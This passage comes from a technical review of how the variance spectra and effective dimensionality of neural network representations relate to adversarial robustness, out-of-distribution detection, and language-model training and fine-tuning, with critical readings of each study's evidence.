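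where β sets its strength and γₙ = 10λ₁₀/n is the target for the n-th eigenvalue. The sum starts at the tenth eigenvalue, because the mouse spectrum followed the power law only from about there. An eigenvalue at twice its target adds 2 to the sum, while one at half its target adds only 0.25, so the penalty mainly acts against slow decay.

They attacked the networks in two ways. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the loss depends on each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps (40 here). After each step, it brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original. PGD usually finds more damaging perturbations than FGSM.

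In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty clearly improved accuracy under both attacks, although the network had never trained on adversarial images. It took more components to explain 90% of the variance in the penalised network than in the ordinary one. By this measure, robustness and effective dimensionality increased together, whereas the argument about slow tails might suggest the opposite.

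In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, imposing a 1/n variance spectrum on all three layers improved robustness, but imposing it on only the last one did not. In a small convolutional network, imposing it on the last layer was enough to improve robustness.

Nassar and colleagues also whitened the second hidden layer of the fully connected network, which flattens its spectrum. The network became more fragile, and imposing a 1/n tail on the next layer did not restore its robustness. Whitening amplifies changes in low-variance directions. If a perturbation moves the representation by 0.005 along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, whitening increases the movement to 0.5. Later layers cannot easily distinguish this larger movement from a real difference between digits. In contrast, whitening a frozen representation before fitting a probe reduced reliance on spurious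 features under another kind of shift.

Networks trained with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which directly limits sensitivity to the pixels, resisted attacks better than the spectrally penalised ones. Their spectra did not follow 1/n, so a 1/n spectrum is not necessary for robustness. The gradient penalty's advantage shrank when the test images contained random noise, and for convolutional networks it reversed.

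### Searching over exponents

Nassar and colleagues tried only one target, α = 1. In *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022) tried many targets, using similar networks and the same two attacks. Their penalty is β|α − α_target|, where α is the layer's fitted decay exponent. They chose each attack's strength so that it roughly halved accuracy, and obtained these results.

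| Network and images | Exponent with the best accuracy on clean images | Exponent with the best robustness |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, digits | About 3 | Robustness rises with α |
| Three hidden layers, digits | 2.4 to 3 | About 2 |
| Convolutional, digits | About 1 | Lower values, without a clear peak |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Below 1 | About 3 |

In every network except the convolutional one trained on digits, robustness was best at exponents well above the value in mice. Higher exponents mean fewer effective dimensions. In the CIFAR-10 network, the exponents that gave the best robustness did not give the best accuracy on clean images.

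In the network with one hidden layer, a weak penalty did not change robustness when its target was the exponent that the network reached without a penalty. This suggests that a weak penalty affects robustness only if it changes the exponent. Stronger penalties generally made the network more robust and brought it to its target earlier in training.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Comparing α = 1 with no penalty doesn't show whether α = 1 is better than α = 2. The smoothness theorem sets a minimum for α and allows any steeper decay, so it doesn't identify 1 as the best value either. For any finite d, the minimum is above 1, so a spectrum that falls exactly as 1/n decays slightly too slowly. If handwritten digits varied in ten ways (d = 10), the minimum would be 1.2. Nassar and colleagues assumed that d was large enough to ignore the difference.

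A penalty's effect also depends on the spectrum the network would have without it. If robustness peaks at an exponent of 2 or 3, flattening an extremely steep spectrum could improve robustness, and so could steepening a flat one. The ordinary networks in the two studies probably had different spectra, because one study used sigmoid units with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and the other used tanh units. Nassar and colleagues' penalty also pulls every eigenvalue from the tenth onwards towards a fixed curve, while Gerum and colleagues' penalty constrains only the fitted slope, so individual eigenvalues can depart from it.

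Gerum and colleagues point out that networks which learn a task well may end up with α near 1 even if forcing α to 1 brings no benefit. This would reconcile their results with earlier reports, including α-ReQ, that the best networks tend to have α near 1. Conversely, a penalty that imposes a spectrum may improve robustness by other means, because training also changes the weights and the sensitivity to each pixel.

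They also suggest that the brain needs more dimensions than a digit classifier because it handles many tasks, while the classifier handles only one and can discard the dimensions that task doesn't need. This is speculative, but it fits the evidence that higher dimensionality helps with new classes.

### Spectra of networks trained to be robust

In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) started with robust networks and measured their spectra. They compared a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18 with versions of the same architectures trained on adversarial images, using each layer's responses to about 2,800 ImageNet photographs. The robust networks had slightly higher exponents throughout, and so slightly fewer effective dimensions, but their exponents were still well below 1.

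Kong and colleagues showed the networks striped patterns of varying fineness and found that the robust networks, which had steeper spectra, also had fewer units that responded most strongly to the finest stripes. Adversarial training seems to reduce the response to fine detail, which lowers the variance in the tail of the spectrum. In this account, the steeper spectrum is a by-product of robust training. The large improvement in robustness came with only a small change in α.

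Two studies of networks trained one layer at a time also connect robustness with faster decay. *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Jiang, Zhou and Huang, 2020) trains each layer to classify digits through its own fixed, random readout. On clean images, the exponent α kept rising with depth, while accuracy peaked at the second layer and then fell slightly. When Jiang and colleagues added increasingly strong random noise to a layer's input, accuracy and α fell together, and the relationship was almost linear in the first three layers. Under FGSM attacks, the relationship was not monotonic.

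The linear relationship between accuracy and the decay exponent α is limited evidence that α affects robustness, because α was measured on the noisy inputs. Random noise adds variance in every direction, which flattens the spectrum and lowers α. It also lowers accuracy, so the two would fall together even if α had no influence on robustness. A better test would measure α on clean inputs and check whether it predicts robustness across networks.

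Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, come closer to such a test. They train each layer to bring the ratio of the distance between images of different classes to the distance between images of the same class to a chosen value. Each layer must also classify the images through a random readout, as before, while the earlier layers stay frozen. In the paper's two-class analysis, the target ratio of squared distances is 1.1, which leaves far more variation within each class than neural collapse does.

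The resulting networks, which had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, were about as accurate as ordinary networks on digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They lost accuracy much more slowly under FGSM attacks and random noise, and their deeper layers were the most robust. Both kinds of network had spectra that followed a broken power law, but the tail fell more slowly in the ordinary ones. Ren and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' fragility to this slower decay. In their own networks, the entropy of the spectrum, which is the logarithm of its effective rank, fell from layer to layer.

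Their explanation is plausible and agrees with the smoothness argument, but the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the spectrum's tail. The new training method changes both the spectrum and the distances between classes, and well-separated classes would be harder to confuse whatever the decay exponent.

### Comparing exponents between studies

The exponents in these studies describe different parts of the spectrum. Jiang and colleagues fitted the first ten eigenvalues, which held more than 95% of the variance, while Kong and colleagues fitted the 10th to the 999th. In a network trained on ten classes, the class means span nine directions, so a fit to the first ten eigenvalues mostly measures how the classes are arranged, while a fit that starts at the tenth mostly measures variation within classes.

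*Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) fits from the 11th eigenvalue to the 200th for this reason. Over that range, the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 images have an exponent of 1.35. Because fitted exponents depend on the range, an exponent of 3 in one study and 0.7 in another may not be directly comparable, and neither is a safe target to use elsewhere.

### Corruptions and attacks can favour opposite networks

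Most of these studies treat random noise and adversarial attacks as two versions of the same problem. But Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, found that a change that improves robustness to ordinary corruptions can make attacks more damaging.

They varied class selectivity, which measures how strongly a unit prefers one class. If μ_max is a unit's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest its average for the others, the index is

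(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. During training, an extra loss term raised or lowered the average index in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and in ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

Lower selectivity made networks more accurate on corrupted images. ResNet-18's average accuracy over all corruptions rose from 13.5% to 17%, with improvements on all 15 types. ResNet-50 improved on 14 of 15, and ResNet-20 on 14 of 19. However, networks with lower selectivity were less accurate under FGSM and PGD attacks. Conversely, training on adversarial images raised selectivity, while AugMix, a data augmentation method that improves robustness to corruptions, lowered it.

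Leavitt and Morcos measured dimensionality as the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance. It was higher in low-selectivity networks, in about the first nine layers of ResNet-18 and throughout ResNet-20. Higher early-layer dimensionality was therefore associated with better accuracy on corrupted images and worse accuracy under adversarial attack. However, they controlled only selectivity and merely observed dimensionality, so these experiments do not show that higher dimensionality caused either effect.

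Sensitivity to pixel changes may explain the result for attacks. Low-selectivity networks had larger derivatives of the output with respect to the input, so a perturbation of a given size could change the output more. Yet these networks were more robust to corruption, so local sensitivity can predict robustness to attacks but mispredict robustness to blur or fog.

Leavitt and Morcos also examined how perturbations change the representation, by subtracting each image's perturbed activations from its clean ones and counting the dimensions of these differences. Attacks produced higher-dimensional changes than corruptions in the early layers, and both kinds of change had more dimensions in low-selectivity networks. They interpret a higher count as meaning that the perturbation affects more units. But if fog shifted every unit by the same amount in every image, the differences would have at most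 one dimension, even though every unit had changed. A simpler reading is that attacks change each image's activations in a different direction, because the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image, while fog changes many images in similar ways.

### Spectra of other matrices

Khachaturov and Mullins also report that lower effective dimensionality is associated with better robustness, but they compute it from the Hessian of the loss, not from the representation. Their study covers more architectures than the others here, including ResNet, ShuffleNet and YOLO networks on ImageNet and five network families on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measure robustness as accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on clean images, so a network that falls from 80% to 40% scores 0.5.

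Networks with lower Hessian-based dimensionality were generally more robust to AutoAttack (a standard combination of four attacks), PGD and random noise, except for ResNets on ImageNet and VGGs on the CIFAR datasets. Within most families, larger networks had lower dimensionality and tended to be somewhat more robust, so size could explain part of the correlation.

In a second experiment, Khachaturov and Mullins compared networks trained by several adversarial methods. After they removed outliers, a fall of 10 in the Hessian-based measure went with a rise of about 5.5 percentage points in the outcome. The networks with the lowest values had been trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly. This reduces the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian measures, so some of the fall follows directly from the training method. Khachaturov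 and Mullins say that their results do not establish a causal relationship.

A penalty can also act on the spectra of the weights. *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024) used such a penalty to improve the robustness of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and of a readout trained on a self-supervised ResNet-18. The penalty uses no data, so it cannot directly constrain the covariance of the representations. The improvement is evidence that limiting how strongly layers amplify their inputs helps, but it does not show whether the decay exponent matters.

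### Small perturbations and larger shifts

Adversarial perturbations differ from the other shifts in their small size. When a change is small enough, its effect on the output is approximately the network's local sensitivity times the change, so an argument about smoothness applies directly. A heavy blur changes the image so much that the sensitivity at the original image is a poor guide to the output. Leavitt and Morcos found a limit to the smoothness argument when they tested the same networks on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Changing selectivity made almost no difference there, although it clearly affected robustness to both corruptions and attacks.

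Smoothness does not protect against spurious correlations. A classifier that measures how green a picture is and calls green pictures "cow" responds very smoothly to its input. For most pictures, no imperceptible perturbation would change its answer, but it would mislabel a cow on a beach. A spectrum that decays more slowly may even be better for learning new classes, because a probe can use detail that a robust classifier has learned to ignore.

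The evidence on representations also comes from fairly small networks. The largest in these experiments are ResNet-50s, with about 25 million parameters, while Odonnat and colleagues probed vision transformers with up to 7 billion. Gerum and colleagues caution that larger networks may have a different best exponent, and transformers an entirely different one. Repeating the interventions at that scale would take a lot of computation, since Nassar and colleagues needed more images in each training batch than the widest layer has units. Repeating the comparison by Kong and colleagues would take much less, because it needs only an ordinary network, a robust version of it and a few thousand photographs.

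## Nuisance variance and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

A network that misclassifies unfamiliar inputs may do little harm if a detector first flags them for a person to check. An OOD detector scores how unusual each input is and flags scores above a threshold. Studies usually report one of two measures. The AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance level. The false positive rate is the share of one group, familiar or unfamiliar, that the detector gets wrong when the threshold is set so that it gets 95% of the other group right. A detector that guesses has a false positive rate of 95%.

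### Dividing by the variance

A common detector uses the squared Mahalanobis distance from a representation z to the nearest class mean:

M(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ C_within⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the mean of class c, and C_within is the covariance within the classes. If uᵢ are the eigenvectors of C_within and λᵢ its eigenvalues, the distance to one class is

Σᵢ [uᵢᵀ(z − μ_c)]² / λᵢ

The detector therefore divides each squared deviation by the variance along its direction. Suppose the within-class variances along two directions are 4 and 0.04. An input one unit from the class mean along the first direction scores 1/4 = 0.25, and an input one unit away along the second scores 1/0.04 = 25. Familiar inputs score 2 on average, because each direction contributes an average of 1. The first input looks more typical than most familiar ones, while the second scores far above their average. An input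 would have to lie ten units from the mean along the first direction to score 25.

Unlike a penalised readout, which relies mostly on high-variance directions, this detector is most sensitive to low-variance ones. Nuisance variation can therefore hide an unfamiliar input. For example, if familiar images vary widely in brightness, a new image's unusual darkness adds little to its distance.

### Coloured marks on medical images

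In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how the colour of an unfamiliar object affects its detection. The title refers to an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

They trained networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using 25,266 photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested 40 detectors, with 3,795 settings in total, on photographs that contained ink marks or a colour chart. Smaller tests used chest X-rays with added squares, and metal nuts and pills with ink on them.

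Most detectors were better at detecting marks that looked more like the lesions, contrary to what one might expect. With a ResNet-18 and the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 77.0% for red ink, which resembles the reddish-brown lesions, and 63.6% for green, purple and black ink. Failing to detect these marks matters because purple ink lowered the network's accuracy by 20 points and black ink lowered it by 9.

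The ink result is less certain than it looks, because only 22 photographs had red ink alone, and averaging over 25 training runs doesn't make up for the small sample. The chart samples were much larger, but the difference in AUROC was only 1.3 points, with 96.7% for the more than 900 small charts in colours similar to the lesions and 95.4% for the more than 1,100 in other colours. Recolouring the charts is better evidence that colour itself matters. Painting the similar charts black lowered the AUROC to 93.8%, and painting the others in the average lesion colour raised it to 96.1%. The metal nuts add little evidence, because there were eight images of each ink colour and the paper labels blue as the similar colour in one place and black in another.

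In the X-ray experiment, Anthony and colleagues varied the features the networks learned. The original networks diagnosed enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the AUROC for detecting added squares was 6.3% lower when the squares were dark than when they were bright. When new networks were trained on images with darkened hearts, dark squares were easier to detect than bright ones.

To connect this with the spectrum, they computed the principal components of the skin images' representations in an early layer and measured how well each one separated marks of similar colours from marks of other colours. This separation had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the component's variance, so colour differences tended to lie along high-variance directions. Many hidden-layer detectors give such directions less weight, and hidden-layer detectors as a group also lost more AUROC on dissimilar colours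 than detectors based on the network's output or penultimate layer (7.1 points against 1.5).

Dividing by a large variance explains why a very different colour adds little to the score, but it doesn't by itself explain why black ink scores lower than red. The high-variance directions still seem to matter. When Anthony and colleagues removed from the representation the five that best separated the chart colours, the difference between ink colours shrank for several detectors, though not for all. This correction requires examples of marks in several colours, so one can't compute it from the training data alone.

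Randomly changing the colours of training images gave less consistent results. Strong changes raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 87.3% for red ink and 75.2% for the other colours, but they barely narrowed the gap between the two and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points.

### Predicting detection from the spectrum

These results concern single directions. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, tested whether the whole variance spectrum of a network's representations of familiar images predicts how well the network supports detection of unfamiliar ones. They compared 22 pretrained vision networks on five collections of images from outside the ImageNet classes.

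Accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well unfamiliar ones could be detected. A large vision transformer with 83.6% accuracy had an average false positive rate of 25.3%, while a version of BEiT v2 with 85.1% accuracy had a rate of 43.6%. The detector worked best on one transformer when it used only the lowest-variance half of the directions, but on others it needed nearly all the directions.

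No single geometric measure predicted detection well for every version of the Mahalanobis distance, so Janiak and colleagues multiplied two together. The first is the slope of a line fitted to ln λᵢ against i for the within-class spectrum, whereas the decay exponent α uses ln i. The second is local intrinsic dimension, which they estimated from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. Detection was better when the product was closer to zero, with a rank correlation of 0.85 for the Mahalanobis distance itself and 0.72 and 0.74 for two variants.

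The slope is negative, so the product is close to zero when the spectrum falls slowly or the local intrinsic dimension is low. Here again, high effective dimensionality and low intrinsic dimension can both be desirable.

The correlation of 0.85 probably overstates how well the product would predict detection in other networks, since Janiak and colleagues chose the product after examining many measures on the same 22 networks. Network width may also contribute to the correlation. If the eigenvalues fall by a factor of a million from first to last, the slope is −0.036 in a network with 384 activations and −0.013 in one with 1,024. The four large networks had false positive rates between 25% and 37%, compared with 42% and 51% for the two small ones, so the slope could partly reflect network size.

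They also propose rescaling each representation before measuring distances:

φ(z) = z/‖z‖^β

This changes the length of z from ‖z‖ to ‖z‖^(1−β) and keeps its direction. With β = 0.5, lengths of 4 and 9 become 2 and 3, and with β = 1 every length becomes 1. A negative β exaggerates differences in length. The best β varied widely between networks and datasets, so they trained a regression to predict it from the geometry of familiar images.

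| Choice of β | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|
| No rescaling (β = 0) | 41.5% |
| All lengths equal (β = 1) | 39.2% |
| Predicted by the regression | 37.5% |
| Best value, chosen with the unfamiliar images | 35.8% |

The regression explained only a quarter of the variation in the best β, but this was enough to recover most of the available improvement. Each test left out one collection of unfamiliar images but kept the same networks, so the regression had been fitted to the best β for each network on the other collections. It might do worse on a new network.

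### When a low rank helps

Uematsu, Haruki and colleagues (2024) compared layers in *Dimensionality-induced information loss of outliers in deep neural networks* and found a more favourable role for low dimensionality. In a VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-10, the stable rank of the covariance matrix rose through the early layers and then dropped sharply. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance depended heavily on the layer and the unfamiliar dataset before the drop, but was consistently high after it for CIFAR-100, house numbers and handwritten digits.

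This may follow from the formula. If familiar inputs occupy only a few directions, their variances along the others are tiny, so even a small movement along those directions gives a high score. The pattern held in several architectures, but detection was poor when the training set had many classes, which Uematsu and colleagues attribute to an insufficient reduction in dimensionality.

This mechanism works only if unfamiliar inputs do move the representation along the directions that familiar ones leave empty.

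### Domain feature collapse

Training on a narrow set of images may remove that movement. A network trained only on tissue slides gains nothing from representing the fact that they are tissue slides, because that fact doesn't help it tell one slide from another. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) state and prove a formal version of this argument in *Domain Feature Collapse*.

They split an input x into class features x_y, which determine the label, and domain features x_d, which determine the domain. The representation z minimises

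I(x; z) − βI(z; y)

where y is the label, β here is a weight on prediction, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Minimising this quantity keeps what predicts the label and discards the rest. The theorem states that I(x_d; z) = 0, so the representation reveals nothing about the domain features. It rests on these assumptions:

- All training data come from one domain.
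- Class features and domain features are statistically independent.
- The class features fully determine the label.
- The representation is a deterministic function of the input and keeps everything the input reveals about the label.
- Training reaches the minimum of the quantity above.

In the proof, every representation that keeps all the information about the label has the same I(z; y), so the best one is the smallest. With four equally common classes, two bits are enough to identify the label. A third bit about the domain features would make the representation larger without improving the prediction.

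The last assumption is the least realistic, because ordinary training does not minimise this quantity directly and seldom discards everything irrelevant. The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to detection, because zero mutual information on the training data doesn't determine how the network responds elsewhere. Suppose a domain feature x_d always lies between 0 and 1 in training, and the representation is x_y + max(0, x_d − 1). The second term is zero for every training image, so it carries no information about the domain. But an image with x_d = 5 adds 4 to the representation, which a detector could use to flag the image.

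The experiments show a partial loss. Yang and colleagues used 11 datasets from narrow domains, including butterflies, satellite images and slides of colon tissue. They trained on two thirds of the classes in each dataset and tested detection on the remaining classes and on images from other domains, such as handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The table gives average false positive rates for a fine-tuned ResNet-50, excluding a rock dataset that they treated as an outlier.

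| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours in the ResNet-50 | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours in a frozen DINOv2 | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours in the ResNet-50 | 64.3% | 2.5% |

If the representations had contained no information about the domain, the false positive rates for other domains would have been near 95%. They were much lower, but still surprisingly high given how obviously the domains differ. The network trained on colon tissue had a false positive rate of 38.2% on handwritten digits when the detector used the highest class probability.

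DINOv2 is a network trained without labels on a wide range of images. The filter in the last row flags an input if it lies too far from the training images in DINOv2's representation, and passes the rest to the ordinary detector. Its success shows that a broader representation contains the missing information, but doesn't prove that the ResNet-50 has lost it, because a detector can also fail to use information that a representation contains. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure mutual information directly.

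### Rank and the missing directions

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, computed the effective rank of a ResNet-50's representation from its eigenvalue spectrum. In six of eight narrow datasets, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes, which is close to what neural collapse would produce.

Dividing by small variances cannot help a detector if unfamiliar inputs also hardly deviate from the mean along the low-variance directions. Implementations often add a constant to every variance to avoid dividing by almost zero, which also shrinks the contribution of these directions. For example, a deviation of 0.01 along a direction with a variance of 0.000001 adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, but only about 0.01 if the constant is 0.01.

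Yang and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 to predict DINOv2's representation as well, with the differences between class means removed. The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 training splits, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue. The average false positive rate of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 25.6% to 13.9% for other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% for new classes. The extra training added specific information about the images, so the higher rank may be a sign of the improvement rather than its cause.

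The rock dataset shows that a high effective rank does not guarantee a low false positive rate. Its effective rank was about 62 times the number of classes, yet in the 2025 experiments its false positive rate for other domains was 44.2% with the Mahalanobis distance, compared with an average of 16.2% for the other datasets. It has only about 1,550 training images, fewer than the network's 2,048 activations, so the estimated covariance is unreliable. Its images are also unusually varied, including one of a marble countertop.

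### Detection and accuracy after a shift

A spectrum that helps detection does not necessarily help accuracy, because it shows how much familiar inputs vary along each direction but not how much weight the readout gives that direction. When fog obscures a familiar class, the original readout stays accurate if the fog doesn't change which class scores highest, but the fog is detectable only if it moves the representation. Both are possible if the movement is along a direction in which familiar inputs vary little and to which the readout gives no weight. In the two-direction example, if the readout gave the second direction no weight, moving one unit along it would add 25 to the Mahalanobis distance without changing any class score.

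Anthony and colleagues argue that accuracy isn't always the right goal. If a mark hides the part of a lesion that a diagnosis depends on, they consider it better to flag the image than to guess, even if the guess is correct.

Detection and transfer conflict more sharply when the unfamiliar inputs come from new classes. If a network mapped all the new classes to one point far from the familiar ones, detection would be perfect, but no probe could tell the new classes apart. Experiments with VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 suggest a milder version of this conflict. Uematsu and colleagues found that detection was reliable after the drop in stable rank, whereas Masarczyk and colleagues found that probes for new classes became less accurate as the numerical rank fell. The two studies used different networks and rank measures, so the comparison is loose, but it gives a reason to balance detection and transfer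 in training instead of looking for one spectrum that is ideal for both.

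## Foundation models: whether the spectrum predicts better than simpler quantities

Foundation models are networks that developers train once on broad data, such as web text, and then adapt to many tasks. Anyone choosing among them can usually find out each model's size and loss on familiar data, and often how it was trained. A spectral measure is worth computing only if it predicts robustness better than these simpler quantities do.

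### Confounding and how to control for it

A training choice can change both a network's spectrum and its robustness. For example, larger language models usually have lower loss on every kind of text, and their wider layers also change their effective rank. Effective rank and loss would then be correlated across models of different sizes even if neither affected the other, because model size is a confounder. Weight decay, the amount of training data and the batch size (the number of examples in each training step) can also be confounders.

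Partial correlation is one way to remove the effect of a confounder z on the correlation between a measure x and an outcome y:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose effective rank has a correlation of 0.80 with OOD loss, and model size has correlations of −0.90 with effective rank and −0.88 with loss. The product of the last two is 0.792, so the numerator is only 0.008, and the partial correlation between effective rank and loss, controlling for size, is 0.04. Predicting effective rank and loss from size with straight lines, then correlating the two sets of prediction errors, gives the same result.

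Controlling for a confounder can also strengthen a correlation. Across Yadav's 52 image classifiers, the correlation between participation ratio and accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.75 after adjustment for the logarithm of the parameter count. But this was the only control, and the classifiers came from 13 architecture families, so other confounders could remain.

Added explained variance is a more practical test. One predicts the outcome from known quantities such as model size, then adds the spectral measure and checks how much more variance the prediction explains in models not used for fitting. The gain can be negative, because an uninformative measure can make predictions for new models worse. It can also be small even when the partial correlation is large. If the known quantities already explain 95% of the variance, a measure with a partial correlation of 0.5 explains a quarter of the remaining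 5%, or about one percentage point.

The two tests show whether the spectrum helps predict robustness for someone who already knows the training settings. They don't settle whether the spectrum affects robustness. If weight decay made a model fragile by changing its spectrum, controlling for weight decay would remove most of that effect.

### A controlled test on 108 small language models

Kulkarni and colleagues applied both tests to their 108 language models, which have 4, 8, 16, 28, 40 or 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The 18 models of each size differ in batch size, weight decay, learning rate, how far the learning rate falls by the end of training, and the amount of training text.

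The study measured the effective rank of two matrices that other studies often treat as interchangeable. One contains the representations, which are the last layer's activations at the final token of each text. The other is the unembedding matrix, the language model's readout, which has one row of weights for each of the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary. The study calculated effective rank from each matrix's singular values and used loss on program code as the outcome.

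| Test | Effective rank of representations | Effective rank of unembedding matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with loss on code | 0.83 | −0.67 |
| Same, controlling for all training settings | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| Added explained variance | −0.009 | −0.004 |

Without controls, models whose representations had a higher effective rank tended to perform worse on code, while those whose unembedding matrix had a higher effective rank tended to perform better. With controls, neither correlation was statistically significant, and adding either measure to model size, compute and the amount of text did not improve predictions. In-distribution loss was a better predictor.

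Model size probably explains much of the original 0.83. Layer width ranges from 64 activations in the smallest models to 768 in the largest. Kulkarni and colleagues divide the unembedding matrix's effective rank by its largest possible value. If they do the same for the representations, a narrow model can score high by using its few dimensions evenly, and narrow models also have higher loss.

The result depends heavily on the choice of control. When Kulkarni and colleagues used a linear regression to remove the effects of size and training text from the loss, the correlation for representations fell to 0.002. When they instead used a scaling law, a standard curve relating loss to size and data, it fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. They take this as evidence that effective rank captures some variation in loss that size and data do not explain. But the small drop may instead mean that the fitted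 curve removed little of the effect of size.

### How training settings change the rank

Kulkarni and colleagues also varied the settings one at a time and found that the effective rank of the unembedding matrix and the ID loss often did not change together.

| Change in training | Effective rank of unembedding matrix | ID loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Depends on model size |
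| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak, not near zero | Rises | Rises |
| More training text | Rises | Falls |

The paper suggests that small batches lower the rank because common tokens dominate each update and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions. The last row of the table is harder to interpret than the others because the runs with more text also used larger batches, which raise the rank by themselves.

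The effective rank of the representations varied much less than that of the unembedding matrix. It hardly changed with batch size, rose under strong weight decay and showed no consistent trend with the amount of text. A finding about the unembedding matrix therefore does not apply to the representations.

A language model can have a low-rank unembedding matrix without performing worse. Pythia-14M, a small language model, gets worse towards the end of training, just as the rank of its unembedding matrix drops sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a nearly identical model that differed only in how it arranges its attention layers, and saw neither change. When they trained it on less text with small batches, the rank became very low, but the loss still did not rise.

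The fine-tuning result best fits the spectral hypothesis. Kulkarni and colleagues continued training their models on Python code and, separately, on mathematical web pages. Models with higher-rank representations ended with higher loss on both before controls, but with lower loss on both after controls. Adding the rank measure raised the explained variance by 7 percentage points for Python and 3 for mathematics. They do not consider the association reliable because it was weaker for mathematics, but its direction after controls matches the results for image networks on new classes.

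All of these models are far smaller than the language models people use. The partial correlation between the unembedding matrix's effective rank and loss was 0.02 at 4 million parameters and −0.48 at 75 million, so the relationship might be stronger in large models. However, each correlation is based on only 18 models and controls for four or five variables.

### Effective rank during pretraining

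Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed larger models through training, using saved checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. At each checkpoint, they took the last layer's final-token representations on web text and computed their effective rank (from eigenvalues) and decay exponent α.

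The loss fell almost steadily, while the effective rank collapsed at the very start, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again. While the rank was growing, the Pythia models' predictions came to match how often short word sequences occur in the training text. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came later, while the rank was falling. Kulkarni and colleagues report this result backwards in their survey of earlier work, associating low rank with memorised word sequences and high rank with generalisation.

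Across checkpoints of the same model, effective rank had a correlation of between −0.62 and −0.89 with accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Training time confounds this result, because accuracy rose throughout training and rank fell during much of it, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Accuracy also rose while rank was growing, so lower rank did not always accompany higher accuracy. SciQ accuracy also measures ability rather than robustness to distribution shift.

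Li and colleagues offer a mechanism for the rise and fall in effective rank. In a small linear model trained with cross-entropy, the common tokens separate first, and the effective rank grows as the model becomes more confident about them. Rare tokens separate later. Because the model has fewer dimensions than tokens, it reuses its strongest directions for them, and the rank falls. The rank did not fall when all tokens were equally common or when the model had enough dimensions for every token. If the same thing happens in full-size models, the rank depends partly on word frequencies and layer width, neither of which has much to do with robustness.

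Removing the ten highest-variance directions from Pythia-1B's representations raised its accuracy on SciQ questions slightly, from 83.8% to 84.9%. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and keeping the top 50 gave 31.8%. Yadav's CIFAR-10 networks, by contrast, kept their accuracy with only nine components. A network with ten outputs needs few directions, while a language model has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens. The participation ratio mostly reflects the strongest directions, so it may be a poor summary of a language model's representations.

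### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further so that it follows instructions. Li and colleagues examined three such stages in Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses, raised the effective rank.
- Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, raised it further.
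- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, lowered it.

They conclude that the first two improve ID performance but reduce OOD robustness, though the evidence is indirect. They took OLMo-2-1B checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached lower loss on held-out conversations from Anthropic-HH. On AlpacaFarm, a different collection of instructions, the loss rose according to the text, but performance levelled off according to the figure caption.

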